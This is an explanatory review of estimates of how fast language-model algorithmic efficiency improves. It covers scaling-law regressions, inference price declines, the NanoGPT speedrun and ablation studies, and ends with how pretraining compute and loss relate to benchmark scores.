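The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods and data at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. They then calculated *b* for the most capable models at each date and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is:

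e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to *k*, which appears inside an exponential. The same rise in *b* would mean a gain of 4.4 times a year if *k* were 0.20, as in the Llama 2 generation, and about 12 times if it were 0.12, as in Llama 3.1. When Ho and colleagues also recalculated the rise in *b* for each generation, the gain ranged from 4 times a year with Llama 2 to 20 times with Llama 3.1. They could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

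Other methods gave different estimates. Estimating *k* from all models at once gave only 2.7 times a year for the most capable models. This is probably too low, because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute, so the fitted slope for compute includes some of the effect of the algorithms. Lines through models of equal capability gave a median of 10 times a year, with individual lines between 2 and 400. Ho's 2026 essay lists another result for the same paper, 20 times a year, from a standard linear regression. The choice of method therefore changes the estimate about sevenfold, even though the capability scores come from the same framework.

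Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons instead of benchmark scores. They estimated how much the horizon lengthens with training compute when methods stay fixed, using the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. A 1% increase in compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%. Efficiency growth then follows from:

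ln *a* = (ln *h* / 0.45) − ln *c*

Here *a*, *h* and *c* are the yearly growth factors of efficiency, the time horizon and training compute. If the horizon doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold, better methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate, based on models with known compute, was also 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37. Ho's summary rounds the estimate to 3. The approach has the advantage of measuring progress on useful tasks and including some post-training. But the figure of 0.45 comes from only two model families, both weaker than the frontier models the calculation applies it to.

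### Differences between developers

The equation in the 2024 study assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could seriously distort the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

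The bias could run in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the effect of methods to data and underestimates progress. If laboratories with weaker methods use more data to compensate, the regression underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on which pattern held.

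Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overstates the rate of progress. It estimated the data exponent β at about 0.04, while controlled experiments, in which every model uses the same methods, give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, compute requirements would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though Whitfill presents the calculation as a first pass because the two sets of results could differ for other reasons.

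*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) addresses part of the problem by estimating a separate efficiency level for each major developer. It uses the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The efficiency shared by all developers rose 7.5-fold between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency rose roughly 3.5-fold per year.

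Differences between developers were larger than that shared gain. Microsoft's models were about 61 times as efficient as those of small developers, probably in part because its Phi models were trained largely on text generated by other models. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The assumption of equal methods is clearly wrong, but relaxing it still gives a rate close to the original 3-fold estimate. This only partly answers Whitfill's objection, because a company's methods also change from one model to the next, and the company may adjust its compute in response.

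The same data show that catch-up can be much faster. The compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. If these falls took the full 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, they amount to 6-fold and 63-fold a year.

### Why the estimates differ

The table brings the estimates together. Ho's 2026 figure is a judgement based on the published evidence and covers all training compute, including post-training.

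| Estimate | Data | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Retraining to a fixed accuracy | 1.7× | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time terms | 2.7× | 1.5–64× (90% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | Slope from Llama models | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama generations) |
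| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | Slope from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | Linear regression, as listed by Ho | 20× | 7–40× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | Lines at equal capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× (across lines) |
| Scher, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | Lines at equal capability | 16× (median) | 2–200× (80%, around his own estimate of 20×) |
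| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons | Horizon growth minus compute growth | 3.5× | 2–37× (95% interval) |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | Regression with developer effects | 3.5× | Not given |
| Ho, 2026 | Published evidence | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

Lines at equal capability measure catch-up progress, and their median estimates are 10 and 16. Most statistical models of language models give estimates between 2.7 and 6. Faster progress in catch-up than at the frontier would produce this gap, but other differences between the studies also contribute.

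Distillation and synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training) lower the training compute that analysts count. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded models known to be distilled. When they put those models back, their main estimate fell from 6× to 5× a year, so distillation does not explain the high figures in that data. But developers often don't disclose how they made a model, so some distilled models may have been in both samples.

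Missing data on post-training can bias an estimate in either direction. Most public compute figures cover little beyond pretraining. If a new model uses 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and an uncounted 10²⁴ for post-training to match an older model, its measured efficiency is twice the true value. The 2024 study measures only pretraining loss, so it misses any improvement in post-training methods, which can make its estimate too low. Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Part of the gap between the older estimates and those for 2023 to 2025 may therefore be a real acceleration.

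Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, so a newer model can match an older one's score without being as capable in ordinary use. This inflates estimated progress. Ho considers this a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of high rates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

Several estimates are around 3, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies are not independent. Several of the studies use Epoch AI's compute estimates, and two take the effect of compute from Llama 3.1, the model family whose results Ho and colleagues found suspicious.

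### Falling inference prices

Prices provide evidence of algorithmic efficiency without relying on estimates of training compute. If customers pay less each year for answers of the same quality, and cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins can't explain the whole drop, models must be using less computation to produce those answers.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collects prices from April 2024 onwards and calculates what each model cost to run through an entire benchmark. Earlier estimates, based on the price per token, had put the fall in price at between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. These estimates overstate the fall in cost when newer models use more tokens per answer, as reasoning models do.

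They then estimated how fast the price fell for models with the same score, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run and which should therefore sell for close to what they cost. Their price fell 4.6-fold. Hardware costs were falling 30% a year, so the part left for better algorithms is:

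4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2

A set of competition mathematics problems gave almost the same result, 3.3. The 90% intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 and from 1.4 to 8.

These figures depend on which models Gundlach and colleagues included. When they used every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the gain after the hardware adjustment fell to 1.9 times a year in mathematics and disappeared on GPQA Diamond. Rates also varied with model quality. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

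Prices also reflect how efficiently a model runs, which can improve without any gain in training efficiency. For example, a developer can train a smaller model on more text, which costs more in training but makes each answer cheaper. The 3-fold figure is therefore better evidence that software in general is improving quickly than that training efficiency triples each year.

### Progress within a single project

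The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Entrants must reach a fixed loss on a standard collection of web text. The chips and the target never change, so measuring progress doesn't require estimating how much hardware a run used or comparing scores from different tests. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR. This is a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5-fold a year.

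Training time can fall without a reduction in the number of operations. Some records came from code that made better use of the chips, including one that gained 30% from a newly released software library. In the identity for effective compute, such gains raise price-performance instead of algorithmic efficiency. METR cites two analyses that count only operations and go back to the original 2019 GPT-2. Both found a gain of about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

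METR also attributed a 6.7-fold speedup in training to techniques taken directly from existing research or software, a factor of 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and a factor of 1.6 to ideas that originated in the contest. Most of the improvement therefore came from catching up with methods that researchers had already developed elsewhere.

The model has only 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and a technique that helps at this size may not help a large model. Some techniques do work in larger models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that first appeared in the speedrun, later helped train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

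Magic, a company that builds coding models, reported much larger gains in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026). It said it could match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the pretraining compute. Magic trained models at several scales, measured how well they predicted text kept out of their training data, and used a fitted curve to find the compute at which they would match DeepSeek's model. The advantage was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the mathematics advantage was only 15-fold.

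Magic made these measurements itself, on tests it designed, and it had chosen its training data to favour coding and AI research over subjects such as local news. Equal loss also did not guarantee equal ability after post-training. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the Magic model with roughly DeepSeek's loss solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic presumes that its rivals used far more reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show which base model was better.

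Magic also calculated that its methods had become 505 times as efficient since late 2024. By the same measure, three open-weight rivals were already 6 to 24 times as efficient as Magic's 2024 methods, so some of Magic's gain came from catching up. The figures show how quickly one developer can improve, but they are a poor basis for estimating an industry-wide rate.

### Choosing a rate

For projections of frontier capability, a reasonable central range for gains in algorithmic efficiency is 3- to 6-fold a year, though 10-fold or more is a real possibility if post-training methods keep improving quickly. Over five years, a 3-fold yearly gain compounds to 243-fold, a 6-fold gain to about 7,800-fold and a 10-fold gain to 100,000-fold, a spread much wider than the uncertainty about chip prices.

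Catch-up rates of 10 to 20 times a year are better for estimating how soon a developer with a small budget could match one of today's leading models. They rest on only two or three years of data, so they are most useful for forecasts of a year or two. Multiplying them by the growth in frontier training compute could overstate progress at the frontier, because developers may achieve these savings only by copying the best models.

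## What the efficiency estimates contain

A forecaster who extends a measured rate of algorithmic progress assumes that whatever produced the gains will continue. New discoveries could keep coming even if training compute stopped growing. But if most of the gains came from applying a few older discoveries in ever larger training runs, further gains would fade once the runs stopped getting larger. Researchers have tried to find out where the gains came from by rebuilding old models and datasets and comparing them with new ones.

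### Testing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency implied by the 2024 scaling-law study by Ho and colleagues. They began with ablation experiments on a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters. It was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

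Most changes made little difference to efficiency. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that rescales the model's internal values. A better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) gave about the same gain. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its input) by 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%. The papers that first proposed such methods generally reported larger gains.

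The gains also did not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four parts at once to approximate the original transformer of 2017. Multiplying the losses from replacing each part separately predicted a 3.43-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit each other, so an old part works worse in a modern model than it did in a model of its own time. Multiplying published gains will therefore overestimate the total.

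At this small scale, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading type of language model before transformers. Published estimates add factors of 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. The four factors multiply to about 60, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

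### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 11 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with training compute.

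If the advantage grows as a power of compute, these two results are enough to estimate the exponent:

ln(26 / 6.3) / ln 30 ≈ 0.42

Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. Extending the line to 2 × 10²³ FLOP gives a roughly 18,000-fold advantage. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to all their training runs, added other improvements, and reached a total of 21,400-fold at that scale.

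They identified one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale. It concerns how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Influential advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured larger models. In 2022, researchers showed that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The older advice was only slightly less efficient in small training runs, but the gap grew as developers scaled up.

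| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (2023) | Gain at 2 × 10²³ FLOP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 725× | 846× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | Nearly 10× |
| All other changes | 2.6× | About 2.5× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes, in logarithmic terms | 89% | 91% |

The years in the table refer to the trend for notable models, and the largest runs of 2025 used over a thousand times more compute.

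A revised version of the paper raises the transformer's measured advantages to 7.9-fold and 29-fold but lowers the total gain by 2023 to 3,360-fold, with 88% of it from the two scale-dependent changes. Under different assumptions, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year over 11 years.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline model. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute and changes nothing else, the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs always save half the compute.

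### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the transformer experiments at about 10¹⁸, so the figures for 10²³ FLOP require extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude. In an extrapolation from 3 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, an error of only 0.05 in the scaling exponent changes the estimated gain by a factor of 2.2. Anson Ho of Epoch AI adds that the exponent itself could change with scale. If it does, extrapolating to large models would give wrong estimates even if the exponent were measured precisely on small ones.

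The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and hardly anyone has made the same effort with LSTMs. An LSTM's results can depend heavily on its training settings. Gundlach and colleagues lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training.

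Other evidence gives the extrapolation some support over shorter distances. It implies a 91-fold advantage for 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated 60-fold for the same transition, and another group estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Studies of scaling exponents disagree. One found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech, while a study of machine translation found little difference between transformers and a hybrid of the two.

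Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated scale dependence, because they treated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as fixed at a factor of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two later estimates of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰. Both studies found that the gain increases with compute, but they disagree about its size. Outside researchers often lack the computing power to settle such questions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes earlier experiments on scale dependence that left out a full mixture-of-experts model for this reason.

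### Separating data from model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues took their figure for better datasets from other studies. Patel and Han measured the effect of data directly in their experiment, where they found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes. The recipes ranged from that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model. The oldest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest held text from scrapes of the whole internet that a trained classifier had selected as likely to improve a model.

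A model's loss depends partly on how closely its training data resemble the test text, so Patel and Han could not use loss to compare models trained on different datasets. They used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, most of them multiple-choice. The two sources of improvement were mostly independent. A simple model that added one effect for the recipe and another for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. It is therefore reasonable to multiply the two gains:

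12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44

This gain averages about 1.9 times a year from 2019 to 2025, with data contributing a factor of 1.5 and recipes 1.2. In logarithmic terms, data account for about two-thirds of the gain. The combined rate is well below the 3- to 6-fold annual gains that most statistical estimates suggest for frontier models.

Patel and Han give several reasons why larger models may benefit less from filtering. A small model has little capacity, so poor text leaves less room for useful text, while a large model can absorb both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text dozens of times gives worse results than training on a larger, lower-quality collection. This problem is acute at the frontier, where developers train models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla scaling recommends for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Forethought cites a study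 that found the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until training on unfiltered text works best.

Better recipes may matter more at larger scales. Many advances in model design keep large training runs from failing or running out of memory. They save little compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might be impossible without them. The two-thirds share for data therefore applies to small models, and the share for frontier models could be quite different.

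The experiment also left out synthetic data, which developers now use widely. If synthetic text cannot extend the supply of training data, progress from data could slow, because there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed collection.

### Progress at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun contest fixes the dataset and the approximate model size. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates the number of operations behind each record and finds that efficiency has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. This treats the contest's starting recipe as equivalent to GPT-2's. Faster code and better use of the chips contributed only about 10% over the whole contest.

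Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of data would add roughly another tenfold gain, bringing the total to about 2.2 times a year. Much of that tenfold gain may come from the amount of text rather than its quality. OpenAI probably made ten or more passes over GPT-2's small dataset, whereas people who later reproduced GPT-2 made one pass over a larger dataset. Gundlach suspects that better text, with the amount held fixed, accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

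The speedrun's methods bring similar gains to models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains for the smaller one. This fits the finding that most improvements have roughly the same effect across scales and that a few exceptions account for the growth in gains with scale. Some of the speedrun's methods may work only at one model size.

The table compares these estimates. The row for nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2, uses a rough breakdown by the researcher Steven Byrnes and excludes the effect of cheaper hardware.

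| Evidence | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, compute growing | 2012–2023 | 6,930× (revised: 3,360×) | 2.2× (revised: 2.1×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 155× | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 2019–2025 | 3.7× | 1.2× |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 2019–2025 | 44× | 1.9× |
| Gundlach, speedrun | 2019–2026 | About 30× | 1.6× |
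| Gundlach, speedrun with data | 2019–2026 | About 300× | 2.2× |
| Nanochat compared with GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | About 100× | 1.9× |

The first two rows show how much of the gain came from growing compute. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a little over half of the logarithmic gain remains, and Forethought notes that the transformer accounts for almost all of what remains. For 2019 to 2023, after the switch to transformers, Gundlach and colleagues' experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, whereas the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain. Either the experiments left out some useful methods or some of the speedrun's gains do not carry over to other models.

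### Do the headline rates measure the same thing?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares three similar rates, from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei and falling inference prices. He argues that they agree only by coincidence, because they describe different things. Epoch AI's estimate concerns pretraining loss, and he thinks it mostly reflects the growing advantage of transformers and Chinchilla scaling. The price-based rate concerns inference, and he attributes it mainly to developers distilling ever better large models into small ones.

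Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes engineering work that analysts already count as growth in compute. Suppose a developer's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The developer buys more chips, communication delays between them lower the rate to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. Inside the company, the engineers' work looks like a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. An outside analyst sees more chips running at the same 60% and records only an increase in compute. A forecaster who multiplies the efficiency gain by the increase in compute counts the engineers' work twice.

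Published utilisation figures collected by a commenter on the essay fit this account. Google's PaLM reached 46% of peak speed in 2022, and Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38% to 43% in 2024. Engineers have evidently worked hard to keep utilisation steady as clusters grew, but steady utilisation does not add to the growth rate of effective compute.

Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data, longer inputs, engineering and post-training separately. As a check, he considers nanochat, which cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. His view is therefore consistent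 with the total saving, but other breakdowns would fit equally well.

The same commenter objected that Byrnes relied on a paper that tested about six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. The missing methods include several from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, among them the optimiser Muon, which the commenter credited with a twofold gain. A co-author replied that the paper covered only the period up to mid-2023. That answers the criticism of the paper, but it also means the paper cannot show how fast methods have improved since. Byrnes accepted part of the objection and raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to about 10-fold.

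Another commenter disputed Byrnes's choice not to count reinforcement learning as efficiency. Under the usual definition of algorithmic efficiency, the commenter is right, because a developer saves training compute if a small model with reinforcement learning matches a larger model without it. Byrnes's low figure therefore covers only part of progress and is unsuitable for forecasting the whole.

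### Measuring progress from one year to the next

If part of the growth in efficiency comes from larger training runs, a forecaster who models a halt in compute growth cannot assume that efficiency will keep growing at its historical rate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this but argues that larger training runs inflate the estimate only slightly when a company compares its methods with those of the previous year. Both years' models are transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs does not affect the comparison, and only methods introduced during that year can inflate the result.

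In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

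Davidson's argument about measurement is sound, but his figures are invented, so the size of the bias is unknown. Even the bias in his example would compound to a factor of about 4 over five years. The bias would be larger after a change like the arrival of the transformer. With the exponent of 0.42 from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, tripling compute in a year would inflate that year's measured gain by a factor of 1.6.

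His defence applies to measurements inside AI companies, which he can only guess at and urges the companies to publish. Public estimates often cover much longer periods, and the 2024 scaling-law study goes back to LSTMs. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the study's data include models of many sizes from the same years after 2018. This should in principle help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs, even though the two are closely correlated.

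### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need training compute to discover and test methods that improve efficiency. Small experiments can mislead them. The transformer had only a modest advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a test at that scale would have shown little of its value in large runs. Ho also quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory restricted to small experiments could therefore reject valuable methods and adopt useless ones.

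*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experimental compute as one of three inputs to research, alongside human researchers and the compute that runs AI systems doing research. The growth of total research effort is the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending:

growth of effort = Σ (share of spending × growth of input)

Suppose, with invented figures, that experiments take 70% of a research budget and researchers 30%, and that each year experimental compute triples and the number of researchers grows by 35%. In logarithmic terms, research effort then grows by 0.7 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.86 per year. If experimental compute stopped growing, that rate would initially fall to 0.09, about a tenth as much. The real shares are uncertain because developers do not publish their spending on experiments in enough detail.

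This calculation does not settle how well additional researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Researchers can readily replace compute if σ is well above 1, but if it is near zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and more researchers add little without more compute.

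Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and researchers were strong substitutes. In an alternative model that accounted for the growing compute needs of frontier-scale experiments, σ was close to zero.

The assumption about experiments makes such a difference because full-scale tests of larger models need more compute. If a company's research compute grows tenfold but a frontier-scale experiment also needs ten times as much, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. If researchers can learn as much from small experiments, the company can run ten times as many of those.

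Data from four companies cannot show which assumption is right, and Whitfill and Wu had to construct their measures of research compute and wages from limited information. They now plan to run randomised trials. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also argues that experiments are the best way to make progress on this question, on which experts disagree widely. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of his model of AI research but notes that it could be a bottleneck. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out that much of the relevant evidence already exists inside AI companies.

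If training compute stops growing, a reasonable starting assumption is that efficiency roughly doubles each year, which is close to the fixed-compute results for recipes and data together. This rate could be too high if new methods require ever larger experiments. It could also be too low, because those results leave out post-training, and Ho observes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute.

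A milder slowdown would have a similar but smaller effect. In the earlier example of flat spending, effective compute grew 4.5-fold a year. If efficiency growth also fell from 3-fold to 2-fold a year, effective compute would grow 3-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from 5.5 months to 7.6.

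## How training inputs relate to measured capability

Forecasting a model's capabilities from its training compute takes two steps. The first is predicting pretraining loss from compute, which researchers understand well. The second is predicting task performance from loss, which is much less reliable, partly because post-training and inference compute can raise performance without lowering loss.

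### From compute to pretraining loss

Without its terms for the passage of time, the scaling law from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues predicts loss from a model's parameters, *N*, and training tokens, *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. If the developer always makes the best choice, the formula reduces to a single input, training compute (*C*):

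*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−γ), where γ = αβ / (α + β)

Here *k* is a constant. Chinchilla scaling, in which model size and the amount of training text grow in equal proportion, corresponds to α = β. In controlled experiments, β is about 0.37, so γ is about 0.185. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above *E* by 10^(−0.185), or about 0.65.

Returns to compute diminish quickly. Suppose a model's loss is 0.40 above *E*. The excess falls to 0.26 with 10 times the compute, 0.17 with 100 times and 0.11 with 1,000 times. The third tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than half as much as the first but takes 100 times as much additional compute.

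*Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, describes the relationship between training inputs and loss as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude when both axes are logarithmic. Developers can therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve and predict the loss of a large run before committing a year of computing time to it. The prediction applies to one set of methods and data, and better methods or data change the curve's constants.

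### From loss to performance on tasks

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is correct. Suppose one token in a hundred determines whether an argument works, and a better model raises the probability of the right token at those points from 10% to 50%. That is a large gain in reasoning, but the average loss falls by only ln 5 / 100, or 0.016.

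Small improvements in per-step accuracy can have large effects on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 97% per step it succeeds in 54%, and at 99% in 82%. A score on such tasks can stay near zero while loss falls steadily, then rise steeply and level off near the maximum.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two ways of forecasting benchmark scores. One-step forecasts predict a score directly from release date or training compute. Two-step forecasts first predict a general measure of capability, such as an Elo rating, and then convert it into a score using an S-shaped curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) also uses general measures of capability, which it derives from the standard benchmark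 results of many model families.

All of these methods must be fitted to past results. Loss alone does not show which abilities a model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can now match some capabilities to losses in retrospect. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's test set began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but the scaling law gives no reason to expect them at those losses in particular.

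### How well pretraining compute predicts benchmark scores

A forecaster can also skip loss and relate compute directly to the scores of finished models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 7,000 models, nearly all open-weight. Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently after post-training, so they estimated what the best ones achieve. Their target was the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. They fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

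attainable score = *y*₀ + *h* × σ(*a* + *b* × log₁₀ *C*)

Here *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve, *h* is its height, and *a* and *b* set where and how steeply it rises. The table gives their estimates for a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Little |
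| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Little |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42% | Little |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves last by fitting them to one period's models and checking them against the next period's. On the four benchmarks with little change, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, more than the intended 2% of new models exceeded the curve.

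This is a fairly easy test because the later periods were only three months long and the comparison covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used. Forecasters usually want to know about larger training runs. Knowing the compute helped only moderately by this measure: the S-curve had an average calibration error of 2.2 percentage points on new models, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The curves also held for most of the 2,400 additional models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated, which developers released up to March 2026. The main exceptions were again in mathematics.

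For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The score on MMLU-Pro rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their advantage on that test. A small model has limited room to store facts, which may be why post-training helps it less with knowledge than with mathematics.

Leaked test questions could also have raised the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on its problems than their scores on an older mathematics test would predict. The difference was small and not statistically significant, so large-scale leakage of those problems is unlikely.

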